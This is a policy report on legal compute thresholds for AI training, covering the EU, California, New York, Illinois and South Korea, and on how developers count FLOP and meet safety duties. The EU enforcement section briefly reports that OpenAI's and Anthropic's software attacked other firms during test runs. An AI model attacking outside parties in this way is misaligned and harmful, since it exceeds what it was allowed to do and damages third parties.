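# Compute Thresholds and Safety Duties in AI Law: Can Developers Comply Without Changing How They Train Models?

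## What a training programme is, and what it would mean for a law to change it

A compute threshold is an amount of arithmetic set in law. A developer that uses more than this amount to train an AI model takes on extra duties. The European Union's AI Act sets such thresholds, as do laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since 2025. The duties range from keeping records to testing a model for dangerous abilities and protecting it from theft. Some proposals would go further by requiring government approval before release or limiting development itself.

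Whether developers can meet these duties without changing how they train models is a separate question from whether the duties are wise. Developers can comply easily with a rule that achieves nothing, and a rule that forces them to redesign their work may be worth the disruption. Answering the first question requires knowing how developers make a model and having a way to grade how much a duty changes that process.

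### How a developer makes a model

A training programme is the work a developer does to produce a model, including collecting data, training and testing, together with the staff, schedule and machines this takes. Most companies keep the details secret. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full public account. The team trained six language models and released the data, the code, the logs and 380 copies of the models saved during training. Its runs are smaller than those of the leading companies, but the order of work is typical.

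Developers first gather web pages, computer code, mathematics and scientific papers. They clean this data, remove material that would give away the answers to later tests, and decide how much of each kind to use. They measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For *Olmo 3* (2025), another fully open model, the developers published a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens for the first stage of training and much smaller pools, of 2 trillion and 640 billion, for the later stages. A growing part of the supply is text written by other models, which made up about 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's data.

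The developer then trains small trial models to try to settle the key choices before the main run, because that run uses most of the computation. The K2 Team, for example, trained three small versions of its planned design, each with two batch sizes (the amount of text processed between adjustments to the model). The smaller batch gave a lower training error in all three, but on separate validation text the improvement was slight, and in one case the smaller batch did worse. The team halved the batch size it had planned for its largest model. If a legal requirement arrives after these trials, much of the recipe is already fixed.

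Developers then begin pre-training, the long first stage of training. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out without any useful content. In each step, the machines feed the model a stretch of text, compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, compute the error (called the loss) and adjust the weights slightly. The K2 Team's largest model has about 375 billion weights and went through 450,000 steps of some 34 million tokens each, or about 15 trillion tokens in all. The finished weights take up 758 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone who copies that file has the model, which is why security duties concentrate on the weights.

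The laws count the arithmetic done in all those steps. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a threshold applies to the total number of operations, not to their speed. One chip performing a quadrillion operations every second would need about 3,000 years to reach 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), the threshold in the American state laws. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token, pre-training the K2 Team's largest model took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the amount at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

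During the run, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, mainly so that training can resume from it after a problem. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps and kept roughly one in twenty for evaluation. Near step 199,555 of the largest model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from a checkpoint just before the jump, but the loss kept jumping at nearly the same step until they went back to step 196,000. Over all of pre-training they returned to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, not counting routine restarts from the latest one. They also replaced the data mixture partway through and continued training from the existing weights.

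Checkpoints matter for safety law because a developer can copy one to other machines and test it while the original run continues. Developers also routinely stop runs and resume them later, so a pause imposed by a regulator would delay training and add to machine rental costs but would not ruin the model.

Many developers now add a stage, called mid-training, before post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, a 2025 paper, defines it as any phase between pre-training and post-training, typically on more specialised data, and notes that the term has no standard definition. In *K2-Horizon*, this stage used another 1.9 trillion tokens of better-curated text, with longer documents and examples of multi-step tasks. If a law recognises only two stages, mid-training belongs with pre-training, because the model is still learning to predict the next token.

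Post-training shapes the model's skills and behaviour. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a checking program scores the model's attempts at a task and the training process adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialist models this way, in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, merged them into one within minutes, and finished with fine-tuning. The whole stage took 13.3 days of running time.

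Post-training can be short, but it has a large effect on what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. According to his figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI's models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical pre-training losses, about 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally. Lawmakers who want safety tests during training therefore need to allow for the possibility that a test on a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training will understate what the finished model can do.

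Developers test at all of these stages, but for different purposes. Early on, engineers look for falling performance and faults in the data. Tests for danger tend to come later, and in the K2 Team's account the safety check is the last item before release. The largest companies also write safety frameworks, plans that name in advance the abilities that would be too dangerous without extra protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trial in which novices simulate key steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, to measure how much the model adds. A framework sets out how such results affect decisions to develop a model further or release it.

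Release may mean publishing the weights or selling access to a model that stays on the developer's machines. Developers usually keep working on a model after releasing it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that the developers of a small Tamil-language model released a preview, found faults, tried to repair it, and then twice restarted post-training from the pre-trained base. They chose a checkpoint from the last attempt for release. One expensive pre-training run can lead to several cheaper successors, so a duty that applies at each release burdens developers quite differently from one that applies once per run.

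### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers needed a measure they could use before there was a model to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, points out that developers estimate training compute in advance for their own budgets, whereas test results arrive only after development and effects on the public appear later still. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), compute has also tended to rise with capability and risk, and outsiders can verify it.

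The early estimate makes duties during training possible. A developer cannot follow a rule about how to handle training data if it learns only after release that the rule applied.

Supporters of the measure know it is rough. Heim and Koessler argue that a compute figure alone should not decide which precautions a developer must take, and Bommasani and colleagues would use it at most as an easy first filter. The link between compute and capability has also weakened. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that much recent progress came from better algorithms and that compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders had expected, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

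### Four grades of change

A duty can touch a training programme lightly or reach into the run itself. The examples in this table are invented.

| Grade | What the developer alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Records and reports only | A law requires a yearly statement of the compute used in each large run. The developer copies the totals from its logs. |
| Added step | Extra tests or logs; the rest stays as it was | A law requires a test of chemistry knowledge halfway through pre-training. The developer runs it on a copy of a checkpoint. |
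| Rebuilt part | Security, data handling, staffing or timetable | A law requires that no single employee be able to copy the weights. The developer moves training to a separate cluster and hires security staff, but keeps its recipe. |
| Changed run | The run's size, method or timing, or whether it happens | A law forbids runs above a certain size without a permit. The developer trains a smaller model or waits. |

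A duty that changes dates can rebuild a part of the programme or change the run itself. Moving a release or shifting people between teams rebuilds a part, while moving the start of the run or interrupting it changes the run. If a duty has several effects, the furthest-reaching one determines its grade.

A grade depends on the developer as well as the law. Bommasani and colleagues expect disclosure rules to be fairly cheap because companies already produce much of the information for their own operations. For a company that does, disclosure is paperwork. A developer that never kept the records has to start keeping them, which is an added step. The halfway chemistry test would take little extra work for a team that constantly saves checkpoints and already employs people who can design such a test. A developer without those people would have to build a testing group.

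Nor does the grade give the price. Legal advice on a difficult form may cost more than a night of automated tests.

### Parallel duties and gating duties

The timing of a duty matters separately from the grade. A developer can meet a parallel duty while training continues, as with the test on a copied checkpoint. A gating duty must be complete before the developer takes the next step, whether that is starting a run, continuing it past some point, or releasing a model.

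A gating duty does not always cause delay. Suppose a safety review takes three weeks and must finish before release. If the developer would spend four weeks preparing the release anyway, and can start the review at the beginning of that period, the review causes no delay. If the review can start only once everything else is ready, it delays the release by three weeks. Even a one-page form can delay a training run if the developer must wait for an official's reply.

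Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has used a gate without any law requiring it. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour follows what its developers intend. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

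The rest of the programme kept going. Small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' Japanese report on the announcement, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, with more than a hundred others to follow, and began to require tightly restricted clusters for its most sensitive training. It was also reviewing its pre-training data and reinforcement-learning tasks. If a statute had required all this, the staffing and the clusters would count as rebuilt parts, and the later start as a changed run. The company also said it would wait longer if the improvements were not good enough by January, so the start depends on meeting a standard, and the date is only an estimate.

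Anthropic is trying out a second restriction that leaves the training run unchanged. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It may still use the model for security and safety research.

### Smaller developers

In this report, a smaller developer is one with less than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a "large" frontier developer under the American state laws. The EU has its own size classes. Revenue is an imperfect guide to resources, since a young company may have little income but several billion dollars from investors. Headcount would be a worse guide. Bommasani and colleagues caution that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may count as fairly small firms by headcount, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek was a small firm when it built a hugely influential model.

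A company's size matters because many compliance costs are fixed. An outside security audit, for example, costs about the same whatever the client's revenue. A $2 million audit would equal 10% of revenue for a company earning $20 million, but 0.1% for one earning $2 billion.

Staff, like money, are in short supply. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists five people for all of the training work, from choosing the model's design to emergency debugging during the run, and three of them also worked on the data. If a new duty occupied one of the five for three months, the team would lose a fifth of its training staff for that time.

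## The thresholds in force and where each came from

Whether a small team must assign anyone to safety duties depends first on which side of a legal threshold its model falls. The European Union, South Korea and California already apply compute thresholds, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. The thresholds range from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP. In California, crossing the threshold means the law applies, while in the EU it may only shift the burden of proof.

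### The EU: statute, guidance and a voluntary code

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties began later. It applies to providers, who develop a model (or have one developed) and supply it in the EU under their own name, wherever they are based. Every provider of a general-purpose model has documentation and copyright duties. Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce those risks.

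The Act defines a general-purpose model without a numerical threshold, as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The 10^23 FLOP threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more compute than this and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

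The Commission derived the 10^23 FLOP threshold from a passage in the Act's preamble that treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality. Developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model of that size on a large data set. At six operations per parameter per token, that is enough for about 17 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion that the K2 Team used. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in its public consultation, but raised it because its examples below 10^23 FLOP were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not regard as typical of what the Act should cover.

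The 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models is only an indicator. A model that used 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model that used less than 10^23 still qualifies if it can handle a wide range of tasks. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

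The AI Act is binding, but the European Commission's guidelines are not, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that rejects their 10^23 threshold should be ready to defend its own reading of the Act. The Code of Practice is voluntary, though a provider that refuses to sign it must still comply with the Act. The Commission accepts adherence to the Code as one way of showing compliance, and a provider that prefers another way must explain why its own measures are adequate.

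### The 10^25 presumption and how to rebut it

Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, unless its provider shows otherwise.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider reports it to two significant digits and explains how it calculated the figure. If the estimate is below, the provider tracks the compute it actually uses during and after training, and notifies the Commission if the total later crosses the threshold. This is a parallel duty because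 training can continue throughout, and it adds only paperwork for a developer that already budgets its compute.

A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong for its model can submit arguments with the notification. It has to show that the model does not, or will not, match the most advanced models. The evidence can be test results or, before training ends, forecasts of those results based on how performance grows with scale. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, size, data and training methods.

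The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 and compares it with the most advanced models at the time of notification. A model only slightly above the threshold should therefore become easier to exempt as the leading models improve. Safety measures such as filters do not help a provider avoid the systemic-risk class, because the Commission views them as reducing a risk that is still there.

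The duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, and the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. If it intends to reject them, the provider first sees a draft decision and can respond. A rejection confirms that the duties have applied since the model met the threshold. The guidelines' procedure sets no deadline for the decision. A developer that hopes for an exemption therefore has to prepare for all the duties, which removes much of the exemption's value for that training run.

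### Designation below the line

The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk when its training compute is under 10^25 floating-point operations, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on the Act. The criteria for judging equivalence, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, its test results and how many people and businesses use it.

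The duties then begin when the provider learns of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

If a provider crosses the 10^25 threshold without notifying the Commission, the Commission can use a separate power to designate the model. The duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model crossed the threshold, and the provider may also be fined.

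Designation is the least predictable part of the EU system for a developer, because it can depend on how popular or capable a model turns out to be, which a company cannot calculate before a run the way it can calculate compute. If designation comes after release, pre-training is long over by the time the company takes on duties that cover the model's whole life.

### How the EU has enforced its rules since August 2026

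The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market from that date. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk uses of AI, did not change that date.

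The AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, require measures to reduce risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. But it prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Swiss news site cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

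The Commission first used the powers within weeks. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed this in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal discussions.

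The Commission did not name the recipients at first. By October it had confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, after both companies admitted that their software had attacked other firms during test runs. In November it asked the two for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and how their safety practices had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Three civil-society groups responded that month with an open letter, which Uuk also summarises, urging the EU to go beyond asking questions and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the ability to check providers' compute figures. This criticism bears directly on the threshold, because the presumption normally starts with the provider's own estimate.

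### The American line of 10^26

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, which required developers to report to the government on models above it. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the number. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the order's.

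California was the first state to adopt the 10^26 threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. New York passed its own law in 2025 and then rewrote it. A law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), explains that the final version, signed on 27 March 2026, brought key definitions into line with California's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois followed on 6 July and became the first state to require independent audits.

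| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces it | Highest civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Attorney General; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
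| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

All three laws use the same two tests, compute and revenue. They don't cover a developer whose models all stay at or below 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. A company of any size that exceeds that figure is a frontier developer and must publish a short report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also protect safety staff at these companies who report dangers.

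A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with no revenue of its own can therefore count as large because of its group's revenue. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report to the state on risks from their internal use of the models.

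The California law and the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cover a person who has begun training and intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold, so they can apply to a developer from the first day of a run. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits the wording on intent but still covers anyone who "initiates the training" of a frontier model.

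From January, New York and Illinois also require a large frontier developer to have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists details such as owners, offices and contact people. The developer must also pay a share of the cost of running the law. Under the grading of duties, the filing counts as both paperwork and a gate, because the developer must file before it can keep working in the state. The penalty for a missing statement is $1,000 a day.

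The main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its report breaks the law but does not face those fines, although in California an employee can still sue it for retaliation. The California Legislature intended a lighter burden on smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also wrote into the law that their models might one day pose serious risks and warrant further legislation.

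### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026 (US International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes a category of "high-performance AI", with its own safety duties, for systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP.

According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a system falls into this category only if it meets the compute threshold, represents the state of the art, and is capable of widespread, significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Eichen gives the compute figure in operations per second, which would measure speed. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the draft decree used a cumulative total.

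The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the law. It can inspect companies and order them to correct or stop a violation, and a company that ignores a corrective order risks a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for the first year. Even after that, a large developer would worry far more about a suspension order than about the fine.

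### What crossing a line settles

The American threshold defines a frontier model by training compute regardless of performance, so a foundation model that took 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the definition even if it outperforms a frontier model that took 1.1 × 10^26. This gives developers certainty but leaves misclassifications uncorrected. An inefficient training run brings duties even if the model is harmless, while a model trained efficiently may escape the law altogether. The definition also gives a developer near the threshold a reason to plan a slightly smaller run, a change to training that no duty in the law requires.

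Officials can correct misclassifications under the EU's 10^25 threshold by accepting a developer's rebuttal or by designating a model below the threshold. This leaves developers uncertain about their status, and a small one may need lawyers and test engineers to prepare its case. In South Korea, a system must reach the compute threshold and also meet other conditions to fall within the regulated category.

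A legal threshold can depend on how much computation went into a model (a compute trigger) or on what the model can do (a capability trigger). The EU's systemic-risk class is legally based on capability, but it uses compute as a proxy so that the class can be applied early. The American laws use compute to decide which companies need a safety framework, then require each large developer to set its own capability thresholds within that framework.

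Compute triggers and capability triggers affect a training programme at different times. With a compute trigger, a developer can hire staff or secure its machines before the run. It may discover a dangerous capability only when it tests a checkpoint, or after post-training. If its framework then calls for protections it has not built, it has to delay the release.

### Who can move each line

| Line | Where it stands | Who can change it |
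|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^23 | Commission guidelines | The Commission, by revising the guidelines |
| EU, 10^25 | AI Act | The Commission, by a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block |
| California, 10^26 and $500 million | Statute | The Legislature; the Department of Technology must send it recommendations every year, the first by 1 January 2027 |
| New York, 10^26 and $500 million | Statute | The Legislature; the new office reports yearly from 2028 and may recommend changes |
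| Illinois, 10^26 and $500 million | Statute | The General Assembly; the emergency management agency reports yearly from 2029 and may recommend changes |
| South Korea, 10^26 | Government decree | The government, by amending the decree |

The Commission can change its thresholds without a new law, and it can add benchmarks to the compute figure as algorithms and chips improve. The American states have to pass a bill to change theirs. New York's office may write rules for carrying out the law and may consider extra reporting requirements, but the definition of a frontier model is in the statute.

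California's Department of Technology must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. It must also align with any federal definition where that fits the law's purposes. These criteria favour compute over capability tests, but they don't settle whether 10^26 is the right threshold, and some critics want 10^25.

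### Four invented developers

Suppose that four companies, none with affiliates, each train one general-purpose language model and sell access to it in all of these places. For the American column, suppose also that the New York and Illinois laws have taken effect.

| Developer | Training compute | Annual revenue | EU | California, New York and Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^23 | Any | General-purpose model | Below the line | Below the line |
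| B | 4 × 10^25 | $60 million | Presumed systemic-risk model | Below the line | Below the line |
| C | 1.5 × 10^26 | $100 million | Presumed systemic-risk model | Frontier developer | High-performance AI if it meets the other conditions |
| D | 2 × 10^26 | $3 billion | Presumed systemic-risk model | Large frontier developer | High-performance AI if it meets the other conditions |

Developer A has only the EU's basic duties. If it publishes the model's weights under a genuinely free licence, without charging, most of the documentation duties no longer apply, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. It would have to use 20 times as much compute to reach the 10^25 threshold, although the Commission could designate its model at any size.

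Developer B's duties differ most between the US and the EU. It used 40% of the American compute threshold and four times the European one, so it has no duties under the three state laws but falls into the EU's most heavily regulated class, regardless of its revenue. Its best chance of escaping that class is to show, with test results, that its model is well behind the leading ones. The Commission could fine it up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only $1.8 million. The maximum fine would be more than a quarter of its annual revenue.

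Developer C exceeds every compute threshold but has the lighter set of US duties. If its revenue passed $500 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer in 2028 without training anything new, and would then have 90 days before the Illinois audit duty began. For developer D, the largest possible EU fine is $90 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

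## How training compute is counted

The four invented developers each had a given compute figure, but a real developer has to calculate its own, usually before training starts. The total depends on which operations the law includes. Two careful engineers who apply different counting rules to the same run can get totals on opposite sides of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### Two ways to estimate the total

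An engineer can estimate from the model or from the machines. The first method uses the model's size and the amount of text:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the forward pass, which makes the prediction, takes about two operations per parameter (model weight), one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four more. A token counts each time the model trains on it. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a developer trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

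Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. A dense model uses all its parameters, but many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of them. The earlier estimate of 2 × 10^24 FLOP for the K2 Team's largest model counts only active parameters. Counting all 375 billion would give 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The Commission's guidelines use total parameters in this formula, but offer it only for some dense language models. For any other design, a developer multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

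The second method uses the hardware:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips actually reach, which is often well under half because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Monitoring software often uses the same word for the share of time a chip is busy. A chip can be busy 95% of the time while running at 35% of its peak speed, so using the busy-time figure would nearly triple the compute estimate.

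Peak speed also depends on the number format, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer should use the peak speed for the format it trained in.

Guessing the utilisation can produce large errors. For a language model with 1 billion parameters, the Commission estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP from a published 370,000 chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the first formula, reaching that total would have taken about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other language model in the Commission's list. Either utilisation was far below 50%, or the published hours included other work.

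### An example run

Suppose that a developer plans a language model with 100 billion active parameters and will train it on 15 trillion tokens, about as much text as the K2 Team used. Pre-training would take:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The developer rents 8,192 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second (the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100), and expects to reach 35% of that speed. Together the chips would perform about 2.8 × 10^18 operations per second and finish in about 37 days, using 7.2 million chip-hours.

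Pre-training alone would leave the model 10% below the EU threshold. But the developer also uses an existing model of the same size to generate 3.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and keeps the best 0.5 trillion for the training mixture. During reinforcement learning, the new model generates a trillion tokens while attempting various tasks, and is trained on them. Generating text requires only forward passes, so it takes two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training.

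| Work | Tokens | Operations per parameter per token | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing synthetic text | 3.5 trillion | 2 | 7 × 10^23 |
| Pre-training | 15 trillion | 6 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: writing attempts | 1 trillion | 2 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 1 trillion | 6 | 6 × 10^23 |
| Total | | | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The synthetic data and post-training add 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventh of the total, which takes the model past the EU's threshold of 10^25. A developer that counted only pre-training would wrongly conclude that the EU does not presume its model to pose systemic risk.

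### What the Commission includes

The annex to the Commission's guidelines sets out two ways to count training compute. For models without systemic risk, including when deciding whether a model passes the 10^23 threshold, only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters count. To decide whether a model passes 10^25, the developer must count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The example run comes to 9.6 × 10^24 on the narrow count, which excludes both kinds of text generation, and 1.05 × 10^25 on the wide count.

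The Commission says that methods change too quickly for a complete list, but it gives these examples for the wide count:

| Work | Does it count? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Training that updates the model, at any stage | Yes | Includes pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Includes samples the developer throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
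| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes | Covers merging, averaging and starting from existing weights |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another |
| Training helper models | No | An example is a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning |
| Testing and red-teaming | No | The work must be purely diagnostic |
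| Research experiments | No | They must help only through what the staff learn |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | The chips still do this work, so a developer using the hardware method has to subtract it |

The example run exceeds the threshold only because discarded data counts. The 3 trillion tokens that the developer threw away took 6 × 10^23 FLOP to generate. Without them, its total would be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. The Commission reasons that the developer needed all the samples to pick the good ones.

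The annex's general rule covers reinforcement learning, though the annex does not mention it by name. The updates change the model directly, and the attempts the model generates are in effect private synthetic data. In distillation, a developer can leave out the compute that trained the parent model, but if the parent generates private training text for the new model, the compute used to generate that text counts.

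The rule for failed runs is less clear. If a developer abandons a run and starts again from scratch, the compute used in the failed run does not count, because it only taught the staff something. That compute does count if the next run starts from the failed run's weights. The annex does not cover the common case where a developer returns to an earlier checkpoint and repeats some steps, as the K2 Team did 40 times. One argument for leaving out the discarded steps is that they did not contribute to the final model. Counting them is safer, though, and simpler for a developer that uses the hardware method.

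The developer of a merged model adds up the compute used to train all its parts. The K2 Team trained five specialist models and combined them, so the post-training of all five would count. Any pre-training the specialists shared would presumably count only once, since the team ran it only once.

Tests do not count toward the training compute total, so a developer can run as many safety evaluations as it likes during training without moving closer to a threshold.

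### The error margin and later updates

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 1.05 × 10^25 for the example run may have used between about 7.4 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. The margin is wide because a developer often has to estimate before training finishes, but it does not change the threshold.

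One wrong assumption can use up the whole error margin. If the example developer multiplied its 7.2 million chip-hours by the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its illustrations, it would report about 1.3 × 10^25 for pre-training. The true figure, 9 × 10^24, is exactly 30% lower. An error of that size is acceptable in itself, but here it would put pre-training above the threshold when it is actually below it.

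The count continues after release. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Suppose the example developer had used no synthetic data and released its model at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If it then spent 10^23 FLOP a month on further reinforcement learning, the model would cross the threshold in the third month, and the developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission. The guidelines do not explain how to treat two products made from one pre-trained base, including whether the post-training compute for both goes into a single total.

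### The American count

California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The New York and Illinois legislatures used the same wording. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that post-training can therefore push a model over 10^26 operations even if pre-training did not.

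The states and the EU both count post-training compute, but the states' definitions are much less detailed. California's and New York's give no formula, no error margin and no rule for synthetic data, merged models or failed runs. They also don't specify which modifications are "material". Because they list what the count "shall include", a court could find that other compute belongs in it too.

According to Cooley, New York's original law also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, however much compute that took, but the 2026 amendments removed that clause. A small model trained on a frontier model's answers is now covered only if its own training takes more than 10^26 operations.

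None of this affects the example run, because 1.05 × 10^25 is about a tenth of the American threshold. But for a developer planning a run of about 9 × 10^25, the treatment of synthetic data could decide whether the law applies. That developer would be wise to use the EU's broad count for both the American and EU thresholds, since it would need that figure for the EU anyway.

### What a developer has to record

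The Commission expects providers to document their estimation method, the assumptions behind it and the uncertainty. The European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines also list computational resources among the contents of the technical documentation that providers keep for the authorities, so a developer well below 10^25 usually needs a compute figure too. To defend a figure near a threshold, it would want records of:

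- the model's design, including its active parameters, and the number of tokens it trained on at each stage, with repeats
- the type and number of chips, the hours they ran and the share of peak speed they reached
- each batch of synthetic data, including the model that wrote it, the tokens it discarded and whether the data is public
- the origin of any weights that the developer merged in or started from
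- training after release, including work by product teams.

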